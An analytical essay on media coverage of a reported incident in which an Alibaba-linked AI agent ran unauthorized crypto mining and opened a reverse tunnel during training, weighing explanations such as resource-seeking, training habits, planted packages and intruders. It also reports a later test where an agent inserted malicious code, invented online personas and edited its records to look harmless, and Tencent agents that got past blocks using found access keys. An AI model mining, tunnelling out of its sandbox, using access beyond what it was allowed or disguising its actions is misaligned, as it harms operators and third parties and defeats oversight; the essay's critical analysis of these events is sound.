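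Nearly all the articles name ROME as the agent responsible. The researchers write only "the agent", though their references to RL records suggest a model in training, most likely an earlier version of ROME. After the incident, they made safety examples for later training, so the model that people can download is probably not identical to the one that mined cryptocurrency. This difference matters mainly to people thinking of using ROME. Live Science could have worried them unnecessarily by writing that the mining "potentially exposes users to legal and reputational damage", because the researchers were describing a risk from mining on their own servers.

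Some articles mention several tunnels, which makes a single event sound like repeated behavior. The researchers describe one tunnel to one outside address. The Block refers to "covert network tunnels" in its opening lines but to a single tunnel further down, while thesythesis.ai and Coin Edition describe tunnels to several addresses or servers.

thesythesis.ai also describes "reinforcement learning over a million trajectories" as the pressure that pushed the agent toward seeking resources. The million is the researchers' figure for ROME's training as a whole, much of which consisted of imitating recorded examples. For RL they selected about 2,000 tasks from roughly 60,000 candidates. The agent would have attempted each task many times, but they do not give the total, so the post's figure cannot support an argument about how strong the pressure was.

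The OECD monitor's entry includes an AI-written explanation that discusses other incidents and never mentions ROME. This would not mislead someone who only wants to know what happened, because the summary above it describes the mining and tunneling reasonably well. The entry's labels, which put the harm under "Economic/Property" and list business as the affected party, also fit the costs the researchers reported.

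## Other explanations for the mining and the tunnel

If the ROME team read its logs correctly, an agent's commands led to the suspicious traffic. Even then, there are more possible explanations than most of the coverage suggested. The agent may have been pursuing a goal, repeating a habit from its training, or following instructions that somebody had planted. An intruder or an employee may have been working through it. The team may also have misread its logs.

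### An agent looking for resources

The Block inferred, and Oramas repeated, that the agent mined because money or computing power would help with its task. The opening post of the LessWrong thread *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons* gives the same explanation. Its author called the event a landmark because nobody had designed the setting to provoke it. Earlier examples were shallow by comparison, since a model only wrote a few alarming sentences in a setting designed to elicit them.

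If the agent was seeking resources, it should have mined more often in tasks where money or computing power was useful and scarce, and it should have tried to spend what it earned. Wang and colleagues report neither, and what they do report fits this explanation poorly. Mining uses up computing power, so an agent that needed more of it would have done better to run its own work on the GPUs. Money would have helped only if the agent could buy something that made a set of tests pass.

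A participant in the thread started by sfv invented a case in which mining would make sense. An agent is told to cut a fictional town's electricity costs, and the engineers expect it to find code that opens and closes railway gates too often. Instead, the agent mines cryptocurrency and offers the coins to anyone who will drive over and switch off the lights in government buildings. The story is coherent, but it requires long-range planning from a model that, if it was ROME, was only average for its time.

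One reader downvoted the LessWrong post for overstating the findings. The reader thought the incident was noteworthy, but wrote that it was not confirmed and not necessarily "for instrumental reasons", because the causes of a model's behavior are hard to diagnose and the paper had not justified or clearly defined the cause it gave. Another participant suggested that the agent might have become distracted during a long task, invented an unrelated goal and mined in pursuit of it. A defender of the post replied that this would still count, because an ape that buys shoes demonstrates that apes can use currency as much as an ape that buys a banana does.

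The reply works only if the money was a means to some other goal. Another participant imagined a model that simply found crypto appealing, for some weird reason, and tried to get some. That model would have acted unprompted, but not for instrumental reasons.

### Habits and misunderstood tasks

An agent can also start a miner without any plan. Language models reproduce patterns from the text they learned from, and ROME's makers drew on about a million popular projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some well-known mining programs are on GitHub, and programmers' forums contain many instructions for reverse SSH tunnels. thesythesis.ai lists mining scripts in the training data among the simpler explanations. If the model occasionally imitated such a script and the attempt still passed its tests, the training software would have rewarded the mining along with the rest of the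 attempt.

RL can make some kinds of misbehavior more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on identical tasks, and the one trained with RL exploited weaknesses in the scoring substantially more often. Such exploits raise a model's score, but nothing indicates that mining raised ROME's. An act that doesn't affect the result should appear in failed attempts about as often as in successful ones, so on average RL would not change how often it occurs. It could still become more common by chance.

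If the mining and the tunnel came from a habit, it would show up as scattered, pointless episodes in unrelated tasks. The violations did recur with "no clear temporal pattern", which fits. But if RL was strengthening the habit, the violations should also have become more frequent, and the ROME paper mentions no such trend.

FutureLab2025, apparently the team's account on X, said the agent took its audit of a server's processor use too far and simulated a miner to "construct a suspicious process scenario". The mistake is believable because miners are a common cause of high processor use, and a model that finds nothing suspicious may well fabricate something. No other explanation accounts so neatly for the agent's choice of mining.

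The post doesn't match the technical report. According to the post, everything happened inside "a strictly isolated sandbox", nothing outside was affected, and monitoring caught it immediately. The report describes behavior outside the intended sandbox, recurring alerts, a connection to an outside computer and higher costs. The post doesn't mention a tunnel. The account may have been describing one of several episodes, playing the incident down, or talking about a different incident.

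### Instructions or software planted in the task

The team built the agent's programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code projects, and agents often install extra software to get such projects running. A commenter in sfv's thread asked why the team blamed the agent rather than, say, a malicious package for pip, the standard tool for installing Python software. In that case, the agent would have run one ordinary installation command, and the package would have opened the tunnel for its author and started the miner.

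Attackers do hide mining software in material meant for AI agents. Chang (2026) reported in *China sounds alarm over AI 'skills' that evade guard rails* that the Chinese cybersecurity agency CNCERT had warned about malicious "skills", add-ons for AI systems that can trick users into running mining software and expose sensitive data. The warning came in June, at least five months after the ROME incident, so it shows only that the method exists.

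A planted package or file would cause trouble whenever its task came up, whichever model was working on it. During RL the team had its model attempt about 2,000 tasks repeatedly, which could produce the kind of irregular recurrence the team described. A planted program would also explain the tunnel, the mining and the probing of the internal network together, since intruders commonly want all three, so this explanation requires fewer coincidences than the others here.

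The main evidence against planted instructions or code is the team's statement that the agent was "proactively initiating the relevant tool calls", which suggests that the commands themselves looked suspicious. One LessWrong participant also could not imagine competent researchers reading the logs and missing a prompt injection. Another replied, "I absolutely can imagine that." A careful reader should find written instructions, since they would appear in the text the model received, but a malicious package might leave nothing in the model's log except a routine installation.

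### Intruders and insiders

An outsider could also have controlled the servers directly. Criminals have long mined cryptocurrency on Alibaba's cloud. Trend Micro's *Groups Target Alibaba ECS Instances for Cryptojacking*, from 2021, describes malicious programs that switch off security features on Alibaba's rented machines. Some also remove rival miners. Attackers now target AI systems too, and Microsoft (2026) described three such break-ins. In one, attackers got into LiteLLM, software that passes requests to different AI models, and stole secret keys, collected data from a database and installed a miner.

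An intruder with free use of a server would normally mine day and night. The ROME team matched the traffic to specific episodes, so if the match was close, this kind of intruder is unlikely. The match is much weaker evidence against an intruder who had altered the agent's supporting software, because the altered code would run only when an agent did.

An employee could have hidden a mining job among the agent's tasks, where odd commands attract little attention. The employee would have had good reason to hide it, because Chinese companies caught mining on a large scale risk fines and losing their electricity supply, according to law-firm articles that a participant in sfv's thread summarized. But the task prompts did not mention mining, so the employee would have had to put the instructions somewhere else, and nothing in the authors' account points to a particular person.

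The tunnel might have a separate, innocent explanation, such as an engineer's shortcut for working from home. The researchers' logs count against this too, since they record the tunnel as the agent's action.

### Errors, exaggeration and an AI-text detector

The team may have misinterpreted its own records. Firewalls raise false alarms, and "consistent with" mining is a cautious phrase. However, the team also says it observed mining on its GPUs, which would be hard to get wrong.

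The researchers seem unlikely to have invented the incident. As a LessWrong participant argued, liars would have tried to draw attention to the story, and the researchers left it out of their abstract. They also admitted that mining took place on company servers in a country that restricts it. Exaggeration is more plausible, because a team that wants to justify a new collection of safety data has a reason to make a messy security problem sound like a discovery about AI.

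Some people doubted the passage because Max Spero had tested the paper with Pangram's detector, which classified most of it as human but the account of the incident as written by AI. In *The first confirmed instance*, one participant called such detectors notoriously unreliable and showed that Pangram's had flagged a paragraph written by hand. Another pointed out that the paragraph began "As an AI language model", which would mislead anyone, and said Pangram's was more accurate than nearly all its competitors. The second participant had thought the passage sounded machine-written before hearing about the test.

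The detector may well be right, but that is weak evidence that the incident didn't happen. People use language models to translate and polish true accounts, and a team at a Chinese company publishing in English had an obvious reason to do so.

The result matters more to the argument about the word "instrumental". A defender of the LessWrong post argued that researchers at this level must know what the word means in AI safety, and that with so many authors, someone must have proofread the text. If a language model drafted the sentence, perhaps none of the authors chose the word.

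### Which model acted

The authors' account of the incident never names ROME. A LessWrong participant noticed that the account appears under data composition, before the part of the report on training. It opens with the team "rolling out the instances for the trajectory", which means having agents attempt tasks and recording what they did. Elsewhere, the authors say they used other models for such work. They collected examples by running agents "paired with different LLMs", then trained ROME to imitate recordings from "an ensemble of expert models".

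On this reading, one of ROME's teacher models did the mining. The participant guessed that it was Anthropic's Claude or a large Qwen model. Another participant linked the idea to the explanation on X, suggesting that perhaps the teacher was staging an attack for the student to investigate.

The wording also supports the opposite reading. The authors mention "RL traces" and twice attribute the behavior to RL optimization, but the team was not using RL to train the teachers, which only supplied examples. "Rolling out" is also the usual term for having a model attempt tasks during RL. The authors also say the mining took computing power "away from training".

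The passage appears where it does because the authors use the story to introduce their safety data. They may have run an early round of RL, noticed the problem, prepared the data and trained again. An early version of ROME therefore remains the more likely source of the mining and the tunnel, though the text is vague enough that either reading could be correct.

If the agent was an early ROME, the headlines with "during training" were right. If it was a teacher model, Oramas's headline and the title of the OECD's entry name the wrong agent. Semafor and hi-tech.ua may also have been wrong to call it Chinese, since the teacher could have been American. The paper's explanation would fail too, because the team's RL could not have changed a model it wasn't training. The story would be more worrying in one respect, because the agent could have been a finished product already in use. Axios's headline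 would not need to change, since "This AI agent" fits any model.

### What the betting odds mean

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions about the world. One of its markets asked whether ROME had really tried to break free. The possible answers included YES and three other explanations. In an undated post, thesythesis.ai gave these prices:

| Answer | Price |
|---|---|
| YES, the agent did it | 45% |
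| An outside party hacked the servers | 22% |
| An insider was mining | 11% |
| The researchers invented or misread the results | 22% |

The market resolves YES if no significant evidence against the agent's responsibility appears before 2028. The 45 percent therefore covers both the chance that the agent acted on its own and the chance that it didn't but no such evidence appears in time.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent acted on its own. Let *q* be the probability that, if it did not, convincing evidence of this comes out in time. Leaving aside evidence that turns out to be mistaken, the probability that the market resolves YES is

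1 − (1 − *p*) × *q*.

Someone who thinks the agent probably didn't do it (*p* = 0.3) and doubts that Alibaba will ever publish its logs (*q* = 0.2) should still buy YES at 45 percent, because the formula gives 0.86. For 45 percent to be the right price, both 1 − *p* and *q* would have to be at least 0.55, so bettors would have to think that the agent was probably innocent and that proof of its innocence would probably emerge. That is optimistic, given that the authors have published two paragraphs about the incident. More likely, many bettors answered the question in the title without considering the rule.

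A LessWrong participant complained that none of the available answers covered an agent that acted unprompted but not for instrumental reasons. Someone who blamed a habit from training had no obvious answer to choose.

The critic who had downvoted the LessWrong post opened a second market, which resolves YES only if significant evidence for the claim comes out. Its price should be lower than the bettors' real belief, because the agent could have acted alone without anyone ever proving it. In principle, their real belief lies between the two markets' prices.

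### Records that could settle it

Alibaba may still have the records needed to tell these explanations apart. Routine operation should have produced several of these records. For example, the ROCK software passes every request from a sandbox to a model through a single component, which could have logged which model answered.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The requests sent to the model | Whether an early ROME or another model was acting |
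| The last commands before each alert | A command to mine points to the agent; a routine installation points to a planted package |
| The software in each affected sandbox | The same package in every case points to a planted cause |
| Network traffic while no agent was running | Continued mining points to an intruder or an insider |
| The account that started each affected run | One person behind all of them points to an insider |
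| The address set to receive the coins | An address copied from a public tutorial points to habit; one tied to a criminal group points to an attack |

The receiving address may be the most useful record on the list. Mining software usually needs an address to send the coins to. An agent that wanted money would have needed one whose coins it could spend, and it could not have spent coins sent to a stranger's address taken from an example on the internet.

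The team could also rerun the affected tasks with a different model, inside a properly closed network, since each programming task comes with a fixed starting environment. If the miner started again, they should look for the cause in the task's files. If only the original model started it, they could vary the task, giving the agent few resources in some attempts and ample resources in others. An agent that was mining to get resources should do it more often when resources were short.

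## Whether "rogue" and "escape" are fair words

Without such records, journalists have to describe an event whose cause is unknown. "Rogue" and "escape" each have several meanings, and only some fit what Wang and colleagues reported.

### What "rogue" can mean

An agent is rogue in the weakest sense if it does something its operators have not authorized. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents "running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". The agents' reasons don't matter under this definition.

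The mining was rogue in this weak sense, because Wang and colleagues call it unauthorized and no task prompt had asked for it. It fits METR's definition less well, because the team had started the agent and knew it was running. Only the mining and the tunnel went on without the team's knowledge.

A stronger sense of "rogue" requires the agent to pursue a goal of its own. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) distinguish an AI that is merely unpredictable from one that seeks resources because they would help with almost any objective, and they assess only the second danger. The ROME account does not show which kind of agent ROME was, because it doesn't indicate what the coins were for. In this sense, "rogue" is unproven but could still be right.

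In the strongest sense of "rogue", the agent resists the people who try to control it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses "rogue AI agents" for systems that could emerge once humans have lost control, and considers whether they might threaten democratic institutions and humanity's future.

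Nothing in the ROME account fits this sense. Wang and colleagues do not describe anyone telling the agent to stop, so it had no order to defy. They write that a reverse tunnel "can" weaken supervision, which is true whoever opens it. The violations recurred, but that would be resistance only if the agent had found a way around someone's attempt to prevent them.

The difference affects what engineers should do next. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends something like a circuit breaker for accidental loss of control and an escalating response for an AI that intentionally undermines its controllers. If ROME's mining was an accident, blocking unapproved outgoing connections might be enough. If the agent was working to stay connected, the team would have to expect it to look for another route.

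Specialists have not settled the vocabulary either. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date", and the paper notes that even a chatbot that gets around a guardrail technically counts as loss of control. *Signals in the Noise* also describes a scale from the research group Apollo Research, whose lowest band, "deviation", covers harm without national consequences and whose highest covers maximally severe and permanent harm. ROME belongs in the lowest band, if it belongs on the scale at all. A newspaper reader can't tell from the phrase "rogue AI" which end of the scale the writer means.

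### What would count as an escape

Wang and colleagues report that the agent's code acted beyond the limits of its sandbox and that the agent opened a channel to a machine outside the company, either of which could be called an escape.

Most people would probably take "escape" to mean that the AI itself got out. For that to happen, the model would have had to copy its parameters to another computer and run there. ROME's parameters would take up roughly 60 gigabytes if stored at two bytes each, as is common, and they sat on separate machines outside the sandbox. The agent's code would have had to reach those machines, read the files, send them through the tunnel and start the model on a computer powerful enough to run it. Wang and colleagues report none of these steps.

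Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence that AI can replicate autonomously as "speculative", because the only two studies they assessed had conflicting results. Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so newer models may be more capable, but ROME was a middling model even for its time.

Live Science's "broke out of its testing environment" is easier to defend than Axios's "freed itself", because code can break out of a sandbox while the model stays where it is. "Freed itself" implies that the model was no longer confined.

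Even "broke out" assumes that something was holding the agent in. The team designed ROCK's network restrictions with "misbehaving or compromised agents" in mind, but those restrictions may have been switched off or too loose, or the agent may have found a way past them. Only the last would be a break-out in the ordinary sense.

### The argument over "rogue"

The case for "rogue" starts with the researchers' own alarm at the behavior, which they call hazardous. Nobody had asked for it, and the violations kept recurring. Few people would object to the word if an employee had repeatedly run a private business on the company's computers and opened a connection that bypassed its security.

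Defenders can add that "rogue" need not imply a mind, since network engineers call an unapproved wireless device on a company's network a "rogue access point". ROME's tunnel was similar because it was an unapproved way into a private network.

The critics' first objection is that headline writers did not use the word in this technical way. They combined it with "secretly" and "to Amass Funds", which describe a schemer. Live Science sided with the critics, denying that ROME had gone rogue because it had made no conscious decision. Consciousness is the wrong test, because a chess program pursues checkmate without it and an agent could pursue money in the same way. A better objection is that nobody has shown that this agent was pursuing money.

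Krueger argues more broadly in Fortune: "One incident is a curiosity. Three in three weeks is a pattern." This argument does not depend on knowing exactly what happened inside Alibaba. If agents from different makers keep doing things that nobody authorized, the innocent explanations for each case become less reassuring, because people who use agents have to deal with the combined effects of all the cases.

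The three incidents are rogue in different senses. The safety director at Meta had told her agent not to act without her approval, and she had to do what Krueger calls the digital equivalent of pulling the plug. Her agent failed to obey, whatever the reason. ROME's agent, as far as anyone knows, had no order to disobey. The three cases show a pattern of unauthorized action, but Krueger concludes that the debate over "AIs turning against humans" can now be laid to rest. That conclusion relies on the strongest sense of "rogue", which the ROME case does not support.

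Three news stories in three weeks are also weak evidence of how often such things happen. Newspapers may have been looking for these stories, and nobody knows how many agents were running without incident. ROME was one of the three only because the press noticed it during those weeks.

Later events supported Krueger's argument better than the evidence available in March did. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents had acted against real people and organizations on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had run the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, about 8 percent, an agent took "autonomous, unsanctioned action". The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people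 online to help get the code approved. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it.

That agent fits the word "rogue" much better than ROME's does. It tried to mislead people who could have stopped it, and the institute published a count of its actions. Yet the press gave both cases the same label. The institute wrote "unsanctioned", Scientific American wrote "rogue", and Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, used the official word in the headline and "went rogue" in the line below it.

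Critics also object that "rogue" hides the engineers' role. People at Alibaba decided what the agent's sandbox could reach and chose a reward that depended only on passing tests. A headline about a rogue agent leaves out both decisions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of describing AI in human terms, gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes. People may talk about the car's poor judgment when the responsibility lies with the developers, the company or the operators. It warns that, in extreme cases, companies could escape blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent".

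Defenders of the word "rogue" fairly point out that calling a trader "rogue" doesn't protect the bank, because people then ask who was supposed to be supervising the trader. But the comparison works only if readers know that a company was responsible for the agent, and most of the ROME headlines didn't name one.

The last dispute is over certainty, because the story rests on one account by the people whose servers were involved, and nobody outside the team has repeated the training or examined the logs. Defenders of the coverage reply that newspapers report single accounts every day, and that this one is more believable because it embarrassed the team. Both points are reasonable, but they only justify writing that the team says an agent mined cryptocurrency, not stating it as fact.

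Krueger's complaint about disclosure also helps the critics here. If AI developers had to let outsiders investigate such incidents, the argument over the word might already be settled.

### A warning from research on apes

Scientists have been too quick to see minds in surprising behavior before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. All twelve researchers worked at the AI Security Institute, whose report a year later did not use the word "rogue".

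The ape research seemed very successful at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from another chimpanzee, Nim, but when he recorded every exchange and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing. Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs long, was a string of requests for an orange. The chimpanzees might only have learned that signing a lot brought food.

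Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the work on scheming. They say researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often without a comparison group or a clear idea of what would count as evidence, and describe the results in language that implies beliefs and desires. In one widely repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be blind. Accounts often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

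Some of this criticism applies to ROME. Washoe might have invented "water bird", or she might have signed "water" and then "bird" because both were in view, and one case isn't enough to tell which. The mining is a similar anecdote, although it happened more than once. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers who publish such examples also report how often the behavior occurred and under what circumstances, but Wang and colleagues reported neither. They also used the word "spontaneously", which Summerfield and colleagues criticize another study for using when simpler explanations had not been ruled out.

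Other parts of the criticism do not apply. Much of the scheming research puts a model in an invented scenario that pushes it towards bad behavior, so the result may show only that models follow hints. As far as anyone knows, nobody at Alibaba was hoping to see an agent mine cryptocurrency. The incident is valuable in one respect, because it happened on real servers during real work. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of dangerous AI behavior and found none whose results clearly carried over to the real world. But they also ask whether a study measures what it is supposed to measure, and a two-paragraph account without logs would almost certainly fail that test. Under their rules, that failure alone would make the evidence "speculative".

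People who worry about AI could reply to Summerfield and colleagues that if the possible outcome is catastrophic, it may be wiser to act on weak evidence than to wait for good statistics. The researchers address this objection, arguing that the importance of a danger should not change how one reads the evidence for it, because claims that later prove unfounded damage the whole field. They also concede that their comparison with chimpanzees is limited, because AI models are becoming more capable every few months and chimpanzees were not.

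Alibaba could have treated the mining as a serious threat on the first morning, cut the connections and kept every log without deciding whether the agent was scheming. Those steps require much less evidence than a news report that attributes a motive to the agent.

### Whether the wording changes what readers think

Critics of describing AI in human terms usually assume that such language affects readers. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this using answers from 815 people in the United States who had passed a reading test.

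Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The articles were about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. For each subject, the researchers wrote two versions with the same content. In one version they wrote that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

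The questions covered several issues in the ROME debate. Participants read about a harm involving AI and ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility. They also said how much they agreed that people might lose control of AI, for example by becoming unable to turn it off.

The human-like wording made little or no difference. The researchers combined the results for both subjects and compared 13 measures, including responsibility and loss of control. The evidence favored no effect on 12 of them and was inconclusive on the other. The result was less clear for language models alone. The evidence still favored no effect on how much people blamed the developer, but it was inconclusive on blame for the AI and on loss of control, the two measures closest to what critics of the word "rogue" fear.

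Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI instead. They came to see AI's effect on society less favorably and lost some confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which shows how many times better the results fit one hypothesis than another, was about 147,000 for the first change and about 37 for the second. Even these articles had little or no effect on how much responsibility people assigned to developers.

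The experiment weakens the claim that a few human-like verbs make readers excuse the company. Hou and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which such language had no overall effect on judgments of AI products. But the experiment doesn't show that the ROME headlines were fair, because both versions of its text stated the same facts. Compared with "attempts unauthorized crypto mining", "goes rogue" adds the claim that the agent turned against its makers. The experiment suggests that readers respond more to what a text claims than to its style. If so, the invented motive and the claim that the agent "freed itself" probably changed opinions more than words like "crafty".

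There are other reasons for caution. Participants read several pages carefully because they had to pass a test, whereas many people saw only a headline about ROME. The researchers also measured opinions right after a single session. They note that small effects could build up over months or matter when a story reaches millions of people.

### "Unintended" at Tencent

In October 2026, both a corporate description and the press's favorite word were applied to the agents that Qué! called rebels for their attempts on Amap. Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers who look for traces of AI agents on the web, reported that these agents were running on the cloud of Tencent, another Chinese technology company. The group had formed around an earlier case in which, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's,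 had used a wiki to trade answers on a timed test.

The Straits Times' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026), a Reuters report, describes agents on Tencent's cloud that were looking up information such as which entrances people commonly use at Chinese parks, museums and zoos. When Amap blocked their ordinary requests, the agents sent requests through other websites and tried access keys they had found in public code. Swarmchasers recorded 2,818 attempts between 28 September and 8 October. Most failed, and the group found no evidence that the agents had breached Amap's main defenses.

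Tencent replied that it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models and that some had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior". It found no deliberate targeting or coordination and promised tighter network controls. Swarmchasers called the agents "rogue", but used the word for agents that act outside their intended scope or complete a task in unintended ways, so the two sides hardly disagreed.

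Some coverage mixed "rogue" with milder descriptions, even within a single article. On 20 October TechRadar published Amir (2026), *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior*. Its headline opens with Tencent's phrase, but its search-engine summary describes "a live fleet of rogue AI agents". Two days later TechRadar published Udinmwen (2026), *Thanks again for your help!*, with "Rogue AI agents on Tencent Cloud" in the headline. The title shown in web browsers omits "rogue" and describes only agents finding other ways around Alibaba's restrictions. The News International's *China's Tencent warns AI agents aren't browsing the web as expected* (2026) reported "rogue yet unintended behaviour". In China, the Beijing News used a word meaning "unexpected" and reported that the agents had tried to get around restrictions.

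Tencent's phrase is too mild, because "web browsing" poorly describes trying out other people's access keys and "unintended" leaves out who gave the agents an open internet connection. Companies have as much reason to understate an incident as newspapers have to dramatize it. The Beijing News had the most useful description because it told readers what the agents had tried to do.

The Tencent agents went too far in looking for zoo entrances, but that search at least resembled an assignment. Wang and colleagues report that their agent's tasks required neither mining nor a tunnel, which makes its behavior harder to explain in this respect. Reuters wrote that Tencent's appeared to be the first known case of "rogue agent actions acknowledged by a major Chinese company", although an Alibaba-affiliated team had published the ROME account more than nine months earlier and Reuters itself had covered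 it in September. The claim can be right only if a technical report by a company's engineers does not count as the company's acknowledgment.

### An accurate headline

The headline "Alibaba-linked team says its AI agent ran unauthorized crypto mining during training" would fit what Wang and colleagues reported and be no longer than the ones newspapers used.

It is close to Cointelegraph's headline, but avoids "attempts" and makes clear whose agent it was. It leaves out the tunnel, which needs a sentence of explanation and belongs at the top of the article. The reasons for the wording are as follows:

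- "Alibaba-linked" tells readers where to direct their questions. "Alibaba" alone would go too far, because the report's collective byline does not name the company.
- "Team" does not suggest outsiders, as "researchers" can.
- "Says" is necessary because nobody else has confirmed the account.
- "Its" shows that the team was describing its own system. The word holds even if the underlying model came from another company, since the team was running the agent.
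- "AI agent" is the authors' term. They do not name ROME in their account of the incident.
- "Ran" means that mining took place. "Mined" could suggest that the agent earned coins, and "attempted" that it failed.
- "Unauthorized" is also the authors' word. It would remain true if a hidden instruction or a malicious file had caused the mining, whereas "on its own" would not.
- "Crypto mining" names the act without a motive. "Stealing" or "making money" would add one.
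- "During training" tells readers that this was not a product failing in a customer's hands, and it matches the stage at which the authors place the behavior.
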